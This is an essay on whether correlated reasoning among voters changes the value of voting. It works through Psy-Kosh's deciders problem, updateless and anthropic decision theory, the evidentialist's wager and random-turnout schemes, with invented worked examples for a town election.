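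Before the toss, the ten can compare two plans:

- yea: 1/2 × $100 + 1/2 × $1,000 = $550
- nay: $700

They should plan to say nay. One of them, Alice, then learns that she is a decider. This had a 1/10 chance on heads and a 9/10 chance on tails, so she should now think tails 90% likely. If all the deciders answer as she does, yea is worth 0.1 × $100 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $910, and nay is still worth $700. She therefore switches to yea. Every other decider reasons the same way and switches too, so over many rounds the charity averages $550 instead of $700.

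The 90% is correct. In 20 typical rounds, ten heads and ten tails, there are 10 deciders in the heads rounds and 90 in the tails rounds, so 90 of the 100 people who learn they are deciders are in a tails round. The $910 is also a correct average, as the table shows, but only over the rounds in which Alice is a decider.

| Rounds | Average if the deciders say yea | Average if they say nay |
|---|---|---|
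| Alice is a decider | $910 | $700 |
| Alice is not a decider | $190 | $700 |
| All rounds | $550 | $700 |

Alice can't choose the group's answer in every round. If she could, she should say yea when she is a decider and nay when she isn't, for an average of $805. But when she isn't a decider, somebody else is, and that person has received the same message and reasons the same way. In every round, at least one person learns that she is a decider, so the message can't help the group say yea more often on tails than on heads.

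One diagnosis is that Alice counts the nine deciders twice, once when she updates towards tails because it has more deciders, and again when she treats her answer as settling all nine of theirs. Suppose she takes credit only for her share of each donation, a ninth on tails and all of it on heads. Yea is then worth 0.1 × $100 + 0.9 × $1,000/9 = $110 to her, and nay 0.1 × $700 + 0.9 × $700/9 = $140. Nay is again worth more, in the same ratio as $700 to $550.

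She could instead stop assuming that the others will answer as she does. Let P be the probability that the other eight deciders on tails all say yea if she does, and Q the probability that they all say nay if she does. Then

- yea is worth $10 + $900 × P
- nay is worth $70 + $630 × Q

The calculation that gave $910 sets both P and Q to 1. A causal theorist who expects the others to keep to the plan sets P to 0 and Q to 1, calculates $10 for yea and $700 for nay, and says nay. If she expects them all to say yea, she calculates $910 for yea and $70 for nay, and says yea. Causal reasoning therefore supports whichever answer the members of the group expect from each other.

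Elections can have this structure when only some people have a decision to make. Suppose it is equally likely that 1,000 or 9,000 of Kang's 10,000 supporters are wavering, and that all the waverers reason alike. Before our voter knows whether she is wavering, she expects 5,000 waverers. Once she finds that she is, she should think it 90% likely that there are 9,000, which raises her expectation to 8,200. If she then counts 8,200 votes as going with her decision, she may be making Alice's mistake.

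### Choosing as if the news had not arrived

An updateless reasoner avoids the switch by comparing policies using the probabilities from before the news. Alice still gives heads and tails a weight of 1/2 each, so yea is still worth $550 and she says nay. *Another attempt to explain UDT* illustrates the idea with people who have copies and don't yet know which copy they are: "You're all your copies at once." Alice's position is similar because her answer applies to every decider the coin might have produced.

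An updateless voter can still respond to polls. For example, her policy can be "vote if the poll is close and otherwise stay at home". But she doesn't let the poll change the weights she uses to compare policies.

This drawback is clearest in a case called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he pays her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid the $100 on tails. The policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, so an updateless agent pays. But when he asks, she already knows the coin landed tails, so paying gains her nothing. Many people find it a strong objection to the theory that she should give up real money for the sake of an outcome that didn't happen.

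### Armstrong's links between decisions

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) tries to find the right decision without settling what people in Alice's position should believe. Anthropic reasoning is reasoning from the fact that one exists or occupies a particular position. His main example is Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters put her to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. Philosophers disagree about whether, on waking, she should assign heads a probability of 1/2 or 1/3.

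Armstrong offers Beauty a coupon, each time she wakes, that pays £1 if the coin fell tails. If she cares about the total her awakenings earn, buying at price x is worth 1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1 − 3x/2, so she should buy at any price below 67p. If she cares about the average per awakening, it is worth 1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1/2 − x, so she should pay no more than 50p. Both calculations use the ordinary probability of 1/2, so a difference in what she values can look like a disagreement about probability.

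These calculations assume that all of Beauty's awakenings decide alike. For people who aren't identical, Armstrong defines a linking as a restriction on the combinations of decisions two agents might make. A linking is self-confirming if both agents make it true when they both believe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players who believe they will choose alike both cooperate, so they do choose alike. If they believe they will choose differently, each prefers to be the one who defects, so both defect and the belief turns out false. An agent who follows anthropic decision theory accepts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same. The agent then picks the best option given the linking, using the probabilities an outsider would use. For Psy-Kosh's deciders, the linking is "we will all give the same answer". If they do, nay is worth $700 and yea $550, so they all say nay and the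 linking is true.

Small differences between people don't always destroy a linking. Armstrong supposes that each of two agents has an independent 50% chance of valuing the coupon at 5p more than it pays, perhaps because of its colour. They can still count on deciding alike when the price is below 67p or above 72p. Between those prices, the belief that they will act alike doesn't confirm itself. Voters who differ slightly in how much they dislike queueing could likewise expect to agree when the queue is very short or very long, but not in between.

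This doesn't extend to a real electorate. Armstrong leaves out linkings that are likely but not certain, and nearly all the links between voters are of that kind. He also says that people who differ need an agreed way to divide the gains from cooperating, but he doesn't supply one. Causal theorists have a self-confirming linking too, since he grants that two agents can each believe the other will decide as if independently, and both be right. A voter therefore can't choose which linking to accept on the basis of self-confirmation alone.

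### A defence of acting on what one has learned

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that an evidential decision theorist can update on her position and act on the result. If Alice can commit before the toss, she should commit to nay, which is the better plan at that point. If she never had the chance and now learns that she is a decider, she should use that knowledge and say yea, since the other outcome of the coin, in the post's words, "simply doesn't exist".

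Critics reply that someone can exploit a person who reasons this way. In Briggs's argument, Beauty is offered two kinds of bet, described here with illustrative figures. On Sunday she can take a bet that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails. Each time she wakes, she can take a bet that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. She values the Sunday bet at $1.50. On waking, she thinks tails is 2/3 likely and knows that she will make the same choice at both awakenings, so she values the second offer at 2/3 × $12 − 1/3 × $19, or about $1.67. If she accepts every bet, she loses $2 whichever way the coin lands.

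According to the post, Beauty would see this on Sunday and commit to refusing the later bets if she could. If she can't, then on waking she faces a single bet that is good given her beliefs, and the combined loss matters only from a standpoint she no longer has. This is consistent, but to accept it we must accept that a person can foresee a certain loss, be unable to commit to avoiding it, and still be rational at every step towards it.

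The post also objects to tailoring beliefs to a decision theory. Alice double counts only if she treats the other answers as correlated with hers and cares about the whole donation. It would be strange for her estimate of how a coin landed to depend on whether she is an evidential theorist or an altruist. An updateless theorist can avoid this objection by letting Alice believe the 90% estimate but not use it to choose.

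Refusing to update can lead to bad decisions when people's choices are only loosely linked. In one of the post's cases, a coin toss determines whether one random person in a group of ten gets a red jacket (heads) or all ten do (tails). Everyone in a red jacket can take a bet that wins, say, $5 on heads and loses $1 on tails. Suppose a woman gets a red jacket, sees no link between her choice and the others', and cares only about her own money. If she doesn't count the jacket as evidence, she values the bet at $2 and takes it. But before the toss she had only a 1/20 chance of winning the $5 and a 1/2 chance of losing the $1, so a plan to take the bet had an expected value of −25 cents. If she updates, she gives tails a probability of 10/11 and refuses. She would also refuse if she chose a policy from her position before the toss, because she would then account for her small chance of getting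 a jacket on heads.

A voter's risk of double counting depends on the sum of her links to other people. If she has a link of 0.0016 to each of nine others, she should expect her choice to be matched by only about 0.01 additional people, so updating is nearly harmless. The risk is much greater if she has the same link to each of 100,000 people, because the expected number is then 160.

A reader of the post argued that agents who could rewrite themselves would stop updating, because they would foresee that their later selves might act against their present aims. Eventually hardly any agents would still update, which is odd if updating is correct. The author replied that those agents would be keeping their predecessors' commitments, and that nobody had made one for him. The reader also asked how far back a person should go. Someone who decides to honour the probabilities she holds today could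 as easily honour those she held at fifteen, since she would have made the same resolution then if she had thought of it. The town's voter faces a smaller version of this question. The evidential count is 640 extra voters if she chooses her policy from the standpoint she had before the poll, but 128 if she chooses it afterwards.

### Wei Dai's doubts

Wei Dai has become less sure of updateless decision theory since he proposed it. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), he says he doesn't know whether this line of thinking is on the right track, and lists problems he believes are unsolved. He has since said he no longer fully endorses the theory, although he still prefers it to any other specific approach he knows.

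Some of Dai's doubts about the theory concern what people want. The theory assumes that an agent's aims don't refer to the agent herself, but most people care specially about their own lives, as Jane cares about her own $20,000. The theory also turns disputes about anthropic probability into differences of preference, as in Armstrong's coupon example. Dai isn't sure this is right, and if it is, he asks where the preferences would come from.

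Causal theorists can also do better than logical ones. Suppose people are paired at random to play a game in which each player either gives the other $1,000,000 or takes $1,000. Logical theorists, who make up 90% of the population, cooperate. The rest are causal theorists, who defect, and nobody can tell the two groups apart. The logical theorists average $900,000 and the causal theorists $901,000. Similarly, a causal Kang supporter can stay at home while the logical ones win the election for him. A causal theorist in such a population has no selfish reason to change his theory, which weakens the argument that logical theorists end up better off.

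Dai also asks how to be updateless about conclusions one has reached by reasoning as well as facts one has observed. A voter who has worked out where her neighbour's reasoning leads may find that conclusion harder to set aside than a poll.

Of the problems Dai lists, the one that affects voters most directly is limited self-knowledge. Updateless decision theory assumes that an agent can read its own source code and inputs, which makes the correlation between its decision and someone else's a well-defined mathematical question. People can't do this, and Dai knows of no settled account of how they should reason about such correlations.

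## A worked estimate for one election

Suppose our voter lives in a town of 100,000 people and wants Kang to beat Kodos. All the inputs below are invented.

- Her forecast of Kang's lead is a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2,000 votes.
- 2,000 other Kang supporters each have a link of 0.05 to her.
- 1,000 Kodos supporters each have a link of 0.02 to her.
- All her other links are 0.
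- Voting costs each person c, and a win for Kang instead of Kodos is worth V.

The links are the ones her decision theory tells her to count, after she has allowed for the polls.

A causal theorist ignores the links. Her ballot moves the whole bell curve one vote in Kang's favour, so its chance of changing the result is the height of the curve at a tie. That is 1/(2,000 × √(2π)), or about 0.0002 (1 in 5,000).

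With the links, she should expect 2,000 × 0.05 = 100 more votes for Kang if she votes than if she abstains, and 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 more for Kodos. Her own ballot adds one more vote for Kang, so his expected lead grows by 100 − 20 + 1 = 81 votes. The bell curve is almost flat over so short a distance, so we can multiply 81 by 0.0002 to find that Kang's chance of winning rises by about 1.6 percentage points, from 49.2% to 50.8%.

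The links add up to 120 extra voters among 100,000 people, an average link of 0.0012. This is not unreasonably large, since the coin-toss model gives the same average if expected turnout is about half and the turnout forecast has an error of 1.7 percentage points. The split between supporters and opponents is much more of a guess.

### The same average from one large bloc

The links could instead be of a different kind, with a 1% chance that 8,000 Kang supporters all decide exactly as our voter does and a 99% chance that their decisions have nothing to do with hers. Each of them still has a link of 0.01 to her, so she should expect 80 more of them to vote if she does. Adding her own ballot makes the average change in Kang's lead 81 votes, as before.

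The change in his chance of winning is smaller. The forecast of a tie is based on about half of the 8,000 voting, as they usually do. If they all decide as she does, Kang leads by 4,000 on average when she votes and trails by 4,000 when she abstains. Each margin is two standard deviations from a tie, so his chance of winning is 97.7% if she votes and 2.3% if she abstains. This difference of 95.4 points has a 1% chance of applying, so it contributes 0.95 points. Her own ballot adds 0.02, for a total of just under 1 point.

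For a bloc of B supporters who decide as she does with probability q, the general formula is

change in the chance of winning = q × [Φ((μ + B/2)/σ) − Φ((μ − B/2)/σ)]

where μ is the forecast lead, σ is its standard deviation, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives to values below x. However large the bloc is, the change can't exceed q, because Kang can't win by more than winning. Many of the 8,000 votes are wasted on making a victory larger than it needs to be.

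A smaller bloc wastes fewer votes. Suppose our voter's link of 0.05 to 2,000 supporters came from a 5% chance that they all decide as she does. They would then contribute 1.9 points, compared with 2.0 if the links were independent. She can therefore ignore the joint distribution as long as every group that might move together is small compared with the forecast error.

The comparison reverses in a safe seat. If Kang is 8,000 votes behind in the forecast, four standard deviations from a tie, and everything else is the same, the bloc would cut his expected deficit to 4,000 by voting, giving him a 2.3% chance of winning. If the bloc stayed at home, he would have practically no chance.

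| What our voter's decision carries with it | Even race | Seat four standard deviations from a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Her own ballot | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 15 million |
| Many weak links, 81 votes on average | 1 in 62 | 1 in 180,000 |
| A 1% chance of a bloc of 8,000, 81 votes on average | 1 in 103 | 1 in 4,400 |

The weak links are worth about 1.7 times as much as the bloc in the even race, but the bloc is worth about 42 times as much as the weak links in the safe seat. Small changes in the lead hardly ever matter in the safe seat, while a change of 8,000 votes sometimes does. The figures are the same if Kang is 8,000 votes ahead.

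The factor of 42 depends on the bell curve's thin tails. With the same centre and scale but the heavier-tailed T distribution that Kremp used for American states, the weak links give about 1 in 3,700 and the bloc about 1 in 1,800, so the bloc is only about twice as valuable.

One commenter on *Voting is like donating thousands of dollars to charity*, a post that works out the causal value of a vote to an altruist, recommended watching the polls and voting only when they are close. This loses very little if safe seats are as safe as the table assumes. Suppose half of the elections our voter faces are close and half are safe. Skipping the safe ones loses her 0.03% of the total gain on the causal estimate, and 2.3% if her decision might carry the bloc. Either way, she makes half as many trips. Another commenter warned that polls become less reliable once people start to act on them.

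### Whose costs count

Jane, the cheese lover of 2010, counts only her own hour and her own money. A voter like her should vote if V, the value of the better result to her, exceeds c divided by the change in the chance of winning. V has to be above about 5,000c on the causal estimate, but only above about 62c with the weak links. If Jane lived in this town, had $20,000 at stake and valued her hour at $20, V would be 1,000c, so she would vote only if she counted the links.

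*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) discusses selfish voters of this kind, starting from the philosopher Arif Ahmed's view that a large election is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. It leaves altruists aside because the ordinary chance of casting the deciding vote may already give them enough reason to vote. It agrees with causal decision theory that the selfish voters should abstain.

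If she counts everyone's costs, the expected cost of her decision is 121c, which includes her own c and the time of the 100 supporters and 20 opponents it brings out. The result then has to be worth 121c/0.0162, or about 7,500c, to justify voting. That is more than the causal threshold of 5,000c, so taking the links into account makes voting harder to justify.

The reason is general. Let d be the change in the chance of winning per vote, s the sum of her links to supporters and o the sum of her links to opponents. As long as the effect of extra votes stays proportional to their number,

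expected benefit = V × d × (1 + s − o)

expected cost = c × (1 + s + o)

If o is less than 1 + s, she should vote when

V/c > (1/d) × (1 + s + o)/(1 + s − o)

If all her links are to supporters, o is 0, the fraction on the right is 1, and the threshold is 1/d, or 5,000. This is the causal threshold, and it doesn't depend on how many supporters are linked to her or how strongly. The 2010 objection that the benefits and the hours grow together holds exactly in this case.

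Positive links to opponents raise the threshold, because opponents spend time cancelling supporters' votes, and negative links lower it. If the same 1,000 opponents had links of −0.02, she would expect 20 fewer of them to make the trip, and the threshold would fall to about 3,400c.

Under logical decision theory, as Yudkowsky describes it, she should weigh the costs to the whole group of similar people against the consequences of the whole group voting. The formula implies that an altruist who does this will often reach the same answer as in the causal calculation. The two answers differ when the effect of extra votes isn't proportional to their number. In the safe seat with the possible bloc, she expects 81 extra voters including herself, and the threshold is still high at about 360,000c, but far below the causal threshold of 15 million c. In the even race, the bloc's threshold is 8,300c,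 above the causal 5,000c, because so many of its votes are wasted.

Schwarz and a reader of his blog discuss an example by the economist John Harsanyi, in which each of 1,000 voters achieves something by voting only if all the others vote. Each has good reason to vote if everybody expects the rest to vote, but none if everybody expects the rest to stay at home. Harsanyi's answer was rule utilitarianism, on which each person follows the rule that would have the best results if all rule utilitarians followed it. They would all vote whenever V is above 1,000c. Schwarz is tempted to say instead that people who choose acts by their total consequences, and know this about each other, should settle on the best of the stable outcomes. Neither answer requires anyone to treat her own vote as evidence about the others.

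The cost c should also include whatever else a voter could do with the time. A commenter on *Voting is like donating thousands of dollars to charity* assumed that campaigns can win an extra vote for $400. Someone who earns $50 an hour could then fund an eighth of a vote by working for an hour and donating her pay instead of voting, so voting is eight times as effective. If she decides to work and donate, some of the people who reason as she does will decide the same. The ratio therefore stays at eight if the links are equally strong for both options. Comparing 81 linked votes with one unlinked donation would wrongly raise it to 648.

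### The evidentialist's wager

An altruist may also be unsure which decision theory is correct. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, *Journal of Philosophy*, 2021) argues that she should usually follow evidential decision theory, even if she thinks causal decision theory is much more likely to be right. The reasoning is that she should give more weight to the theory under which more is at stake, and that the existence of people whose choices are linked to hers raises the stakes under evidential decision theory but not under causal decision theory.

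They illustrate this with a version of Newcomb's problem about medicine. One box contains one dose of a life-saving cure. The second contains ten doses if a predictor who is right 99% of the time predicted that the chooser would take only that box, and otherwise it is empty. On the evidential view, taking only the second box saves 9.9 lives on average and taking both saves 1.1, a difference of 8.8. On the causal view, taking both saves exactly one more life than taking only the second.

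Suppose the chooser gives evidential decision theory only a 1% chance of being right. Causal decision theory then has 99 times the weight, so the evidential stakes would have to be 11.25 times as large before she should take one box. They can be that large if her choice is also evidence about what other people facing the same choice will do. If her taking one box is evidence that each of them is 1 percentage point more likely to do so, 1,025 such people are enough, since 1 + 1,025 × 0.01 = 11.25. MacAskill and colleagues think this number is conservative, given how many people may live in the future.

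Links among supporters raise the stakes for an altruist, as MacAskill and colleagues say, without changing the threshold for voting. Suppose V is 6,000c and all the links are to supporters. A single vote is worth about 1.2c and costs c, for a net gain of 0.2c. If the links add up to 100, the evidential gain is 101 times as large, but both theories already recommended voting. If V were 4,000c, both would recommend staying at home, so the wager makes no difference in either case. The two theories disagree about the boxes, however, even when the chooser is the only person involved.

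The two theorists disagree once we put the linked opponents back. At V = 6,000c, the causal theorist still gains 0.2c by voting. The evidential theorist gains 97c from the better chance of winning but counts 121c in costs, a net loss of 24c. By the wager, an altruist who gives evidential decision theory a 1% chance of being right should therefore abstain, because 1% of 24c is slightly more than 99% of 0.2c.

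In the safe seat with the possible bloc, uncertainty about which decision theory is correct is a reason to vote. If V is a million times c, voting has an expected loss of 0.93c on the causal theory and an expected gain of about 147c on the evidential theory, so a 1% chance that the evidential theory is correct is again enough to favor voting.

MacAskill and colleagues discuss a case that resembles having linked opponents. A chooser who will give her winnings to charity has an evil twin, who makes the same choice and gives half as much to an organisation that undoes the charity's work. The twin cuts her evidential stakes from $9,600 to $4,800, while her causal stakes remain $10,000. MacAskill and colleagues consider such cases rare, because it would be a striking coincidence if a large number of linked people cancelled most of the good she does. That is reasonable for people scattered across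 the future, but an election always has opposing sides, and whatever brings one side to the polls may well bring out the other.

Elections also differ from boxes of medicine in how the benefits add up. Each linked chooser can receive ten doses of her own, so every additional chooser adds to the total benefit. Linked voters in one town are all trying to produce the same result, so once Kang's victory is certain, further votes take effort but add no benefit. This limit doesn't apply to linked voters in other elections, since they affect different results.

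MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that whether anyone should hedge between decision theories at all is still an open question. They argue for hedging partly with examples, such as one in which the open box holds only a stick of gum and the closed box might hold a million doses of the cure. They think the chooser should leave the gum, even if she favours causal decision theory. But someone who is unsure about decision theories should presumably also be unsure about rules for hedging between them, and then about rules for choosing between those rules. MacAskill and colleagues assume that this regress has a solution but don't offer one.

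### Voting by lot

A group that takes everyone's effort into account may be able to get nearly the same result with far fewer trips to the polls. One way is for everyone to vote with the same small probability, as a commenter in 2010 expected followers of updateless decision theory to do. Suppose 52,000 people in the town support Kang and 48,000 support Kodos, and each votes independently with a probability of 10%. On average, 5,200 people vote for Kang and 4,800 for Kodos. The standard deviation of the lead is √(100,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 95 votes, so the expected lead of 400 is 4.2 standard deviations. Kodos wins about one time in 80,000, and about 90,000 people stay at home.

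How far they should reduce turnout depends on V. If the better result benefits each citizen by $10, as Edlin and colleagues assumed, and each trip costs $20, V is $1 million, or 50,000c. Full turnout would cost 100,000c, twice V. The table assumes that Kang really is the better candidate for the town as a whole.

| Probability that each person votes | Expected cost of trips | Chance that Kodos wins | Trips plus expected loss from a Kodos win |
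|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100,000c | 0 | 100,000c |
| 10% | 10,000c | 0.001% | 10,000c |
| 5% | 5,000c | 0.2% | 5,100c |
| 2.5% | 2,500c | 2.1% | 3,600c |
| 1% | 1,000c | 10.2% | 6,100c |

The best probability is about 2.5%, well below the commenter's upper limit of 10%. It would have to be higher in a closer contest. If the town has only the original forecast (a lead of 0 with a standard deviation of 2,000 at full turnout), a 10% turnout picks the less popular candidate about one time in seven, mostly when the candidates are nearly tied.

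A serious weakness of the scheme is that the minority can win by cheating slightly. If Kodos's supporters vote with a probability of 11% while Kang's keep to 10%, Kodos gets 5,280 votes on average and Kang 5,200. Kang's supporters would then raise their own probability, and turnout would climb. The scheme is stable only if people on both sides expect that if they break it, the other side will be breaking it too. The commenter's assumption that everyone follows the same theory is meant to guarantee this, but supporters of rival candidates have different aims, so the same theory might not lead them to the same probability.

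Causal theorists on either side would also be tempted to break it. With the original forecast and a 10% turnout, the chance that one more vote changes the result is about 1 in 550, nine times as high as at full turnout. Someone who draws the lot to stay at home therefore has a stronger causal reason to vote than before. Edlin and colleagues describe a similar feedback among socially motivated voters, which keeps turnout at moderate levels, such as half the electorate. A logical theorist has to consider that others who drew the same lot are thinking about ignoring it for the same reason.

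An official voting procedure could achieve some of the savings without depending on links between voters. *Assessment Voting in Large Electorates* (2017) proposes combining compulsory and voluntary voting. It argues that in a large electorate, the final decision would almost certainly match the majority's preference, at a total cost similar to ordinary voluntary voting.

### Which inputs matter most

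Each row of the next table changes one thing in the original example. The last two columns give the smallest V that justifies voting, first for someone who counts only her own cost and then for someone who counts everybody's.

| Change to the example | Change in Kang's lead | Change in his chance of winning | V needed, own cost | V needed, all costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 1.6 points | 62c | 7,500c |
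| No links | 1 | 0.02 points | 5,000c | 5,000c |
| All links half as strong | 41 | 0.8 points | 120c | 7,500c |
| Links to supporters half as strong | 31 | 0.6 points | 160c | 11,500c |
| Links to opponents 0.1 instead of 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 points | 5,000c | 1 million c |
| Forecast error of 4,000 votes | 81 | 0.8 points | 120c | 15,000c |
| A 1% chance of a bloc of 8,000 instead | 81 | 1.0 points | 103c | 8,300c |
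| Kang 8,000 votes behind | 81 | 0.0005 points | 180,000c | 22 million c |

The safety of the seat matters most by a wide margin. What matters next depends on whose time our voter counts. If she counts only her own, she needs to know the overall strength of her links, since halving them all doubles her threshold. If she counts everyone's, halving them all makes almost no difference, and she needs to know the ratio of linked supporters to linked opponents. With links of 0.1 to the opponents, her decision brings out 100 people on each side, so 200 others would spend their time voting for Kang to gain one vote.

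V is uncertain too, because she may be wrong about which candidate is better. *Voting is like donating thousands of dollars to charity* allows for this by subtracting the probability that a voter is wrong from the probability that she is right. A voter who is 55% sure should count only a tenth of the difference between the candidates, which multiplies every threshold in the table by ten. For someone who is 70% sure, has a 1 in 5 million chance of deciding an American presidential election and puts the stakes at $700 billion, the post values a vote at $56,000. Its highest estimate, for someone who is 90% sure, should be $1.6 million given its inputs, but the post subtracts 30% instead of 10% and gets $1.2 million.

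If the 2010 guess of between 0.01 and 20% referred to the chance of winning, its range includes both the 1.6 points of the worked example and the 0.02 points of the causal estimate that the commenter was attacking. For someone who counts only her own cost, the break-even V would be anywhere from 5c to 10,000c, which is too wide a range to help most voters decide.

In the example, the expected total rises by 121 votes, whereas the rival guess was about one. If the links to opponents were 0.1, the total would rise by 201 but Kang's lead would rise by only one. The causal estimate of Kang's chance of winning would then be right, even though the guess about the total would be far too low.
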